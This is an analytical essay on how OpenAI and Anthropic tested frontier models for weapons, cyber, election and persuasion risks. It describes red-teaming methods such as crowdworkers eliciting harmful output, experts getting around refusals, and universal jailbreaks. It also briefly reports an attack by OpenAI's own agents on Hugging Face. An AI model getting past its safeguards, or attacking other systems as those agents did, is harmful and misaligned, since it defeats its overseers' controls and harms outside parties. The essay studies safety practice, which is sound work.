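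The credit list is limited as evidence because it doesn't distinguish someone who spent an afternoon trying prompts from someone who spent six months on them. It also omits ARC's staff, who did the replication test, and doesn't show who reported to whom.

Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, a short profile, describes Shoker as leading OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studies how advanced AI could affect international security. She was not a typical natural scientist or platform moderator. Much of the technical knowledge came from outside experts, including specialists in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. This weakens the idea that a lack of scientists on staff kept enforcement teams from assessing weapons risks. A team without a biologist could have hired one for ten hours if it had thought to ask about those risks and had permission to spend the money.

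### Willner's own first test

In the Harvard talk that Iyer transcribed, Willner recalled that content moderation was one of the first things he and his colleagues tried when they got access to GPT-4 in August. The trial, in which GPT-4 matched his decisions more than 90% of the time, began the same month OpenAI started recruiting outside experts.

OpenAI's account of this work explains why it appealed to people who wrote rules. When GPT-4 mislabelled an example, staff looked for a gap in the policy's wording that could explain the mistake. They also used GPT-4 to label examples for training smaller classifiers, which people then reviewed. One sample policy, on sexual content, resembles Facebook's manuals in style and counts elves and Bigfoot as people and unicorns as animals.

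Habit and mandate would explain this episode equally well. Given a powerful new model, the head of trust and safety asked how it could help sort content, which was his job. The trial also required some of the skills that a capability evaluation needs. Willner picked a task, compared the model with an expert and found an ability that the company had not yet put to use. He was looking for a benefit, but the same method could have tested for a danger with the right expert and questions.

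### Who proposed the tests

The credits list who did the work but not who suggested it. Trust and safety staff could have asked for the weapons tests and left them to Shoker, or the idea could have come from policy researchers, managers or outsiders. The participants' accounts do not settle this. Kahn described what OpenAI asked her to assess, but not who decided to ask. The OpenAI researchers who ran the weapons tests were unavailable when Gaulkin contacted them. Shoker said on Twitter that the system card included so few examples about weapons because OpenAI wanted to inform readers without helping "bad actors".

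The origin of the replication test is clearer. Its argument, tasks and testers all came from alignment research, and Barnes's interviewer recalled that she had been working on this sort of testing since at least the summer of 2022. She did not say whether ARC or OpenAI made the first approach. There is no sign that the idea came from enforcement staff, and it would have been an odd one for them, since the threat involves no malicious user.

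These tests suggest that OpenAI's leaders did not see release as a complete substitute for trying to anticipate risks. They kept part of the earlier approach, and OpenAI wrote that it was balancing reducing risk against learning from deployment. Some testers saw merit in this. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for harmful content, says in Smith (2023), *The risk surface is massive*, that predicting how people will use such models is very difficult. Heather Frase, who tested whether it could aid crime, told Murgia that systems behave differently in real use.

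But wanting to learn from release does not explain why OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC could test the final model. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how its launch plans might affect the risk that competing developers would lower their safety standards in a race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce that risk. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after training finished.

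## Anthropic, 2022–2026: policy testing and weapons testing side by side

Anthropic, founded by former senior OpenAI staff, tests its Claude AI models both against its usage policy and for their ability to help with weapons. It has described both kinds of test, as well as an earlier study in which members of the public decided what to test.

### The crowdworker study

In 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude, its researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to try to get its models to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports 38,961 such attempts.

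The workers saw a few example topics but chose their own. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), the company left the choice to them because the work was purely research and few standards existed for attacking language models. The company also let workers avoid subjects that would upset them. After each message, the model gave two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained another model on the workers' comparisons to score how harmful an answer is, then used those scores to make the original models safer.

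Anthropic tested three sizes of model, each in four versions. One had almost no safety measures, one had a long prompt with examples of good behaviour, one generated sixteen answers and showed the two that scored as least harmful, and one had been trained on human feedback. Larger models were harder to attack only in the version trained on human feedback. The version that picked from sixteen answers was the hardest to attack overall, apparently because it tended to be evasive.

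Reviewers then labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Facebook moderators would have recognised these subjects, partly because the researchers had drawn on the industry's content moderation guidelines when they wrote the labels, but reviewers also often used the label "Other".

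The workers missed attacks that specialists might have tried. The models had trained partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for malicious programs. Some workers did ask how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers doubted that these workers could judge the answers. Even on ordinary subjects, reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so some reused a template that asked for insulting terms for one group after another.

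Trust and safety professionals advised on the study, but mainly on how to protect workers from distressing material. AI researchers designed it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the paper. The designers had never run an enforcement team, so enforcement habits can't explain why the test mostly found offensive speech. When people without special knowledge choose what to attack, they will probably choose harms they have already seen online.

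### Policy Vulnerability Testing

In its trust and safety work, Anthropic uses a more directed method called Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which outside experts probe Claude on topics that the company's usage policy covers. Anthropic has worked with Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation.

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes policy testing in detail. Staff and outside experts first chose policy areas and possible misuses, such as disinformation aimed at voters. The experts then asked Claude each question several times, starting with ordinary ones, such as which forms of voter ID Ohio accepts, and moving on to deliberate attempts to break the rules. They checked the answers against Anthropic's policies and the facts. An earlier version of Claude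 sometimes gave outdated information about voter registration.

After each round, the experts and Anthropic's staff looked for gaps in the rules and safeguards. On election information, they settled on about ten remedies. One was to state Claude's knowledge cutoff date in the instructions it receives with every conversation. Another was to reward Claude in training for referring people to official sources. Anthropic also clarified its election misinformation policy and retrained the software that checks conversations against it.

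Expert testing is slow, so staff had a language model write hundreds of similar questions. They checked 64 of more than 700 questions on European elections and found that 89% were relevant. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 95%, which is good enough for comparing versions of a model. In repeat tests, Claude improved by 47.2% in how often it mentioned its cut-off date where it should, and by 10.4% in referring users to reliable sources.

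Policy Vulnerability Testing works much like Anthropic's policy enforcement, except that experts supply the cases before users do. Enforcement, which includes banning users who break the policy, starts only when someone tries to misuse Claude.

### The biology project

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes a six-month project on biological weapons that included more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts.

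The experts and Anthropic's staff began with threat models, asking which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurately and how often a model would have to provide it. Causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information in sequence, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The experts then learned how to question the model and get around its refusals. They used a secure interface without the trust and safety monitoring that Anthropic runs on its public service, since that monitoring would presumably have flagged many of their questions.

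The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could help that attacker do things that would otherwise be impossible for them. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fairly fast, and warned that the risks might become real within two to three years.

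Anthropic published almost no figures, because it considered the details too sensitive. It had not yet measured how much faster a person could work with a model than with a search engine, and listed this as an important future experiment. Its claim about models speeding up attackers therefore rested largely on expert judgement. OpenAI's testers had made at least a rough comparison between GPT-4 and search engines.

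The project also led to training changes that helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and to filters that made it harder to extract a long chain of expert information. Anthropic had added both to its public model by the time it published the results.

### The tests compared

| | Crowdworker study | Policy Vulnerability Testing on elections | Biology project |
|---|---|---|---|
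| Source of the target | Each worker's own idea | Topics in the usage policy | Threat models written with biosecurity experts |
| Model version | Research models with different safety measures | Released and research versions of Claude | A model without the public service's monitoring |
| Time | At most about 3,900 hours | Repeated rounds from mid-2023 | More than 150 hours over six months |
| Output | 38,961 rated conversations | Breaches, factual errors and about ten remedies | A judgement of ability, new tests and a forecast |
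| Decision served | How to train safer models | How to word rules, adjust Claude and enforce the policy | Which safeguards present and future models need |

The 3,900-hour estimate is based on the slowest pace that Ganguli and colleagues mention, two sets of five conversations an hour. Even if the crowdworkers worked only half that many hours, they spent more than ten times as long as the biology project did and learned little about weapons.

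According to Anthropic, policy testing and weapons testing follow the same progression. Experts describe a threat and probe the model by hand, then standardise their questions, and a language model writes many variations. The main difference is what counts as a finding. If Claude responds to a question about how to grow a dangerous bacterium with a fluent recipe that would fail in the laboratory, a policy tester would record a breach, because Claude should have refused, while a weapons tester would record that the model lacks the skill. A refusal satisfies the policy tester but, as Barnes noted when her team tested GPT-4, leaves open whether the model has the skill.

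Different people led the two kinds of work. When Anthropic listed the six teams that did research on AI risks, Trust & Safety was among them. A former UK government official on the technical staff led the weapons work from outside those teams and was setting up a new research team for it. More recently, Anthropic has assigned Policy Vulnerability Testing to its Safeguards team and the study of possible future risks to its research teams.

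### Stronger protections in May 2025

The window forecast in July 2023 ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, shortly before it opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for severe risks.

The policy required ASL-3 for any model able to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers thought it was different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the protections as a precaution.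 It had described its plans for the protections seven months earlier.

The protections use tools familiar to trust and safety teams, including classifiers, monitoring and checks on customers. But Anthropic built the classifiers without waiting for abuse. Staff wrote down which uses were forbidden, which were clearly acceptable, and which were possibly acceptable but relevant to the threat. A language model then generated examples of each, and staff trained the classifiers on them. The first versions covered only biological weapons. The classifiers check both what the user types and what Claude writes, and can stop an answer. Vetted organisations can get exemptions.

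Anthropic mainly tried to block universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past all of a system's protections and would let someone obtain help through a long series of steps. It did not try to block every fact about weapons, since some, such as the chemical formula for sarin, are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic paid outsiders to search for universal jailbreaks. They found a few that might have worked, which the company says it could fix.

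ASL-3 also protects the model's files, since a thief could use them to run Claude without the filters. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which would make files this large slow to copy. The enforcement loop doesn't cover this risk, because someone running a stolen copy has no account to ban.

The activation shows that Anthropic took its forecast seriously, but the company itself made the forecast, ran many of the tests and decided when to act. An experiment with real novices would provide better evidence.

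### A randomised trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that Anthropic had just added to its public version.

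The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

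The models may still have helped. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

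The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect when successes were so rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate seen in the group without AI, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success about 36% of the time and a tripling about 73% of the time.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. For DNA assembly, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and unsuitable materials, errors that a novice may not notice. Forty per cent of the group with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A more practised user might have got more help.

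The trial also did not cover buying materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to link the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial is the closest thing to an independent check on the forecast. Most participants were undergraduates, and more than four-fifths studied science or a related subject, so they resembled the people described in Anthropic's threshold. Claude Opus 4 and competing models did not give them a large, obvious advantage. But Anthropic had only said that it couldn't rule out the danger, and the trial's results were too uncertain to rule it out either.

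### The 2026 system card

In June 2026, near the end of the forecast window, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. By then Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is much like the 2025 threshold, concerns whether a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons and whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need.

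Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though the company found it hard to be fully confident about this. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The tests were far more elaborate than in 2023, but most of those involving human participants were small. In one, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, but with only three people in the comparison group, that result could easily be misleading.

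The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a planning exercise on defending rice against an engineered fungus. Six biologists each spent 16 hours working with a specialist in using AI. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. Even if all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

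Mythos 5 also scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Such scores may not predict how much a model helps in practice, since models that did well on similar tests had made no clear difference in the laboratory in the novice trial. In a trial of plans for biological attacks, all five teams' plans had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

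By September 2026, after the window had closed, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It still placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

The forecast therefore looks about right by Anthropic's own assessment, but no independent trial has confirmed it. Its wording makes a firmer verdict difficult. Anthropic said that the risks "may be actualized", which could mean either that models would have the ability or that someone would use it. Anthropic also limited the forecast to models without safeguards and then added safeguards, so the forecast could still be right even if nobody ever makes a weapon with Claude's help.

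### What Anthropic's starting concern explains

Policy testing is partly forward-looking. Outside experts lead it, and some of it takes place before release. Before Claude 3 was released, Anthropic's Trust & Safety team tested the models, the first in the Claude family that could read images, for new ways of causing harm with pictures. The company began preparing for the 2024 elections in July 2023, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024). The Safeguards team now considers how likely and how widespread a misuse would be when it writes rules, and the usage policy covers cybersecurity.

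Policy testing still has to start from a topic already in the policy. Election disinformation was an obvious candidate after years of experience with it on social media. Biological weapons could have been included too, since Anthropic's policy staff were used to hiring outside experts on subjects they did not know.

Anthropic's leaders had worried about catastrophe from the start, so the company is a poor test of what trust and safety staff would do on their own. In the July 2023 post, Anthropic traced the biology project to earlier warnings from AI researchers. The post also mentioned Amodei's testimony to the US Senate and the safety commitments that companies had made at the White House five days before. The project had been running for about six months by then, so the commitments can't have prompted it. A company whose founders cared mainly about spam and fraud might have had an equally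 good policy team but run no weapons tests.

Concern among leaders was not enough by itself. Anthropic's leaders were no less worried in 2022, when their crowdworkers found mostly hate speech and insults. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that some attacks needed expert judges, and suggested asking specialist organisations to do the testing. Within months, Anthropic was working with biosecurity experts, who began by describing how an attack would unfold. This sequence fits the explanation based on expertise better than the one based on habit, since the researchers who ran the first study had no enforcement habits to overcome.

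## OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023–2026

OpenAI had hired outside experts for a few hours each to find out whether GPT-4 could help with weapons, and had credited one staff member with the work. In October 2023 it announced a permanent team for such questions, called Preparedness, to test models for catastrophic risks, forecast how those risks would grow, and write a policy on what the company would do about them.

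### Why OpenAI wanted a second team

The timing was partly political. OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and in late October it reported its progress to the British government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety. In that report, OpenAI (2023) described three groups. Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely. Superalignment had four years, and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023, to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Preparedness would identify and prepare for severe misuse of increasingly capable models.

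In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Mądry, the computer scientist who led Preparedness, explained how OpenAI divided work among its safety teams. Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment about bad AI, and Preparedness about "bad people doing bad things with AI". Safety Systems and Preparedness differed mainly in time frame, because Mądry wanted his team to work out how malicious people's abilities with AI were changing and what they would be able to do next.

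He also said the company could not wait for abuse, because if its staff discovered a model already doing serious harm, they might be too late to stop it. Thieves would also have more reason to steal a model with dangerous abilities, so strong security had to come first.

OpenAI began its policy by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risks had "fallen far short" of what was needed. Mądry also said there was not much science in the field yet. Both statements describe a gap in the science rather than a failing of OpenAI's enforcement staff, which fits the explanation from expertise better than the one from habit. But the new team did not consist only of newcomers. Mądry mentioned two colleagues by first name, and one of them, Todor, is probably Todor Markov, who had led the work on OpenAI's moderation classifier. If so, a researcher who had worked on detecting hate speech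 moved to catastrophic risk once a team existed to study it, though his move is little evidence about people who wrote rules or reviewed cases.

### The framework of December 2023

On 18 December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI intended these to be the smallest set needed to give warning of any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine.

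Each category had four levels. The definitions for cybersecurity and persuasion, simplified here, matter most for what happened later.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation | Matches a low-quality article |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time for key tasks | Matches a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person |
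| High | Develops attacks on well-protected systems without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI called its risk levels speculative. On persuasion, it reasoned that effective content normally takes a lot of human effort to produce, but that a model could produce anything up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

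Staff would then score each model twice, first without safeguards, using the best prompts they could write and extra training for the particular misuse, and then with safeguards on. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was Medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

For example, suppose a model scores High for cyberattacks without safeguards and Medium with them. OpenAI could release it but would have to protect its files as it would a High model's. An enforcement team usually sees only the safeguarded model, since it monitors the product customers use.

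OpenAI planned to repeat the tests during training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. It also wanted forecasts, because tighter security takes a long time to build and had to be ready by the time a model reached High.

The last part was a search for risks that nobody had listed, which OpenAI called "unknown unknowns". Staff would follow new research and watch for unfamiliar kinds of misuse. OpenAI also ran a public contest, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best accounts of a plausible but unusual danger. Hundreds of people entered, and the winning ideas included tampering with patients' medicine doses and crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, for example in radicalisation or politics, but none of the nine winning titles OpenAI listed mentions either subject, perhaps because the judges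 gave marks for uniqueness.

Preparedness reported every month to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. The group made recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, whose decisions the board could overrule. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed much of this but objected that nobody below the leadership could veto a release. He also thought OpenAI should stop training when the next step might produce a Critical model, since if it stopped afterwards it would already have one. He found the persuasion levels far too vague and wanted them defined by how many people a model could persuade, of what, and under which conditions.

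### Two readings of Mądry's statement

Twelve days before the framework came out, Mądry described the plan to a forum of US senators. Mądry (2023) said in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* that much of the company's understanding of safety had come from releasing successively more powerful systems, which let staff learn from "observed risk and misuse". He added that the importance of empirical understanding was also the main reason for the work on catastrophic risks.

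Mądry may have meant that his team would learn about catastrophes as OpenAI had learned about spam, by observing cases after release. That method does not suit catastrophic risks, because nobody can study engineered epidemics by waiting for a few to happen. If he did mean this, his statement would be strong evidence that OpenAI was using release as a substitute for testing in advance.

The other reading depends on the word "empirical". Mądry told the senators that he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and forecasts based on data. A laboratory can measure whether a model writes an attack that works on a test computer, without anyone attacking a real one. On this reading, the new work relied on evidence, as the old work did, but gathered it before any harm occurred.

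The second reading fits better because the framework's main rules depend on test scores before release, but the first still describes part of it. In his talk three days later, Mądry said that people sitting in a room would never think of some dangers, and that only "the creativity of the whole of humanity" would reveal them. OpenAI also let reports of misuse influence its risk scores. So it planned to test in advance for the dangers it had named and to rely partly on release to reveal the rest. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company that learns by repetition may fail to anticipate a sudden jump in ability, which is when the danger would be greatest.

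### Cybersecurity: a threshold written years ahead

When OpenAI wrote its cybersecurity levels, GPT-4 was still poor at turning software flaws into working attacks, and no existing model matched the descriptions in the upper levels.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, keeps only two levels: High, for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical, for abilities that could create a new kind of danger. The Critical level for cybersecurity had required attacks on all software. It now requires them on "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet and close to a change Mowshowitz had proposed. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it learns about existing risks from past releases, but that new releases may need strong safeguards against harms that have "never been realized".

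In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It made the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

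Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the answers during training. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

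OpenAI chose and ran these tests itself, but some later results are easier for outsiders to check. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers a model specialised in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

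OpenAI could use the threshold to measure models, but it had not finished the rules that went with it. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and promised a new version before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already pointed out that the response to Critical models was missing. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still promised a revision. Two weeks later, the company assessed Astra under the 2025 version.

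OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller work continued. Since it had not yet formally designated Astra as Critical, it could argue that the rule on halting did not apply. The pause also followed the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the framework alone doesn't explain it.

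Records of customer misuse could not have supported the Astra designation, because Astra had no customers. Enforcement became important in the next step. Astra's protections include trained refusals, classifiers, investigations of suspicious use and stricter limits for accounts that look risky. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Catching the remaining 8.5% would require other methods and people who know how abusers behave.

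### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked list. It now tracked a risk only if it met five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the ability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
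- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right.

OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI also left it off the list of research categories, which covers abilities that might qualify later. The 2023 persuasion category had included tests of deception, and part of this remains in the new research categories, which cover models that deceive the people overseeing them.

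OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each criterion. It said that the category did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left the rest to the company's existing enforcement loop, made up of the Model Spec (its published guidelines for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also said that it would keep studying how persuasive its models were.

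The timing made some people suspicious because OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and under the 2023 rules OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems approached them. But the same revision allowed OpenAI to release High models with sufficient safeguards, so a High score for persuasion would no longer have blocked a release by itself.

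Other critics objected to the decision itself. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapons attack or hacking.

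OpenAI's severity criterion is hard to apply to harms with many causes. Hate speech in Myanmar plausibly contributed to harm on the scale OpenAI had in mind, but it remains unclear how much. A criterion that requires a clear path from one model to thousands of deaths will tend to exclude such harms, however large they are.

### Champion debaters against chatbots

The researcher's point about testing was serious in 2025. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the University of Oxford have tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026 and later revised.

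In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them which it was. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The models used for persuasion came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

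The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Some had won places through a tournament of 1,154 people. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals. Each had about eight hours of paid preparation, and they competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers later coached 43 of them with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

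| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | Lead of AI over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models beat every group, and there was no evidence that a few exceptional humans outperformed them. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments. Only three were above the AI average by a margin that would look significant on its own, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

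Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore tested a slowed version that took 92 seconds to reply and wrote about as much as a debater. The models did not follow length instructions exactly, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

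Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the model's average so far. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. The slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner gave them false information.

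In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people will give a campaign 14 minutes of their attention without pay. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which probably slowed them down. The results don't cover speeches or face-to-face conversations.

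### What enforcement can see of persuasion

The experiments came close to providing the numbers that Mowshowitz had wanted in 2023. The AI models were well past Medium on OpenAI's old scale. One definition of that level was the persuasiveness of a conversation with a typical randomly chosen person, and the models moved opinion almost three times as far as random members of the public did. It is impossible to say whether they reached High, because a national leader's influence depends on trust and a large audience, which a 14-minute chat does not measure.

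Measurement was therefore possible, but the experiments took seven months and needed thousands of participants, so a company that releases a new model every few weeks could not repeat them for each one. It could run a smaller version once a year, or whenever cheaper tests showed a large improvement.

The propaganda campaigns that OpenAI's investigators have caught mostly had tiny audiences, whereas the experiments measured the effects on people who stayed to talk. If the main obstacle for propagandists is reach, OpenAI was right that persuasion does not yet belong in the same risk category as engineered viruses. The decay of the effects also supports that view. But the evidence from enforcement would lose much of its value if propaganda moved from posts that few people read to chatbots that people already use every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people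 talk to chatbots each week, and that the companies that run them could decide which positions their models will argue for. A trust and safety team can ban a propagandist's account, but it has little power to stop its own employer from using a model this way.

OpenAI has also changed the rules it relied on instead. In October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, which means helping users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledged its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

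Persuasion has partly returned to OpenAI's formal risk assessments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's own criteria had excluded persuasion thirteen months earlier, and it most likely returned because regulators asked for it.

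## Meta, Google and China: when content testing came first

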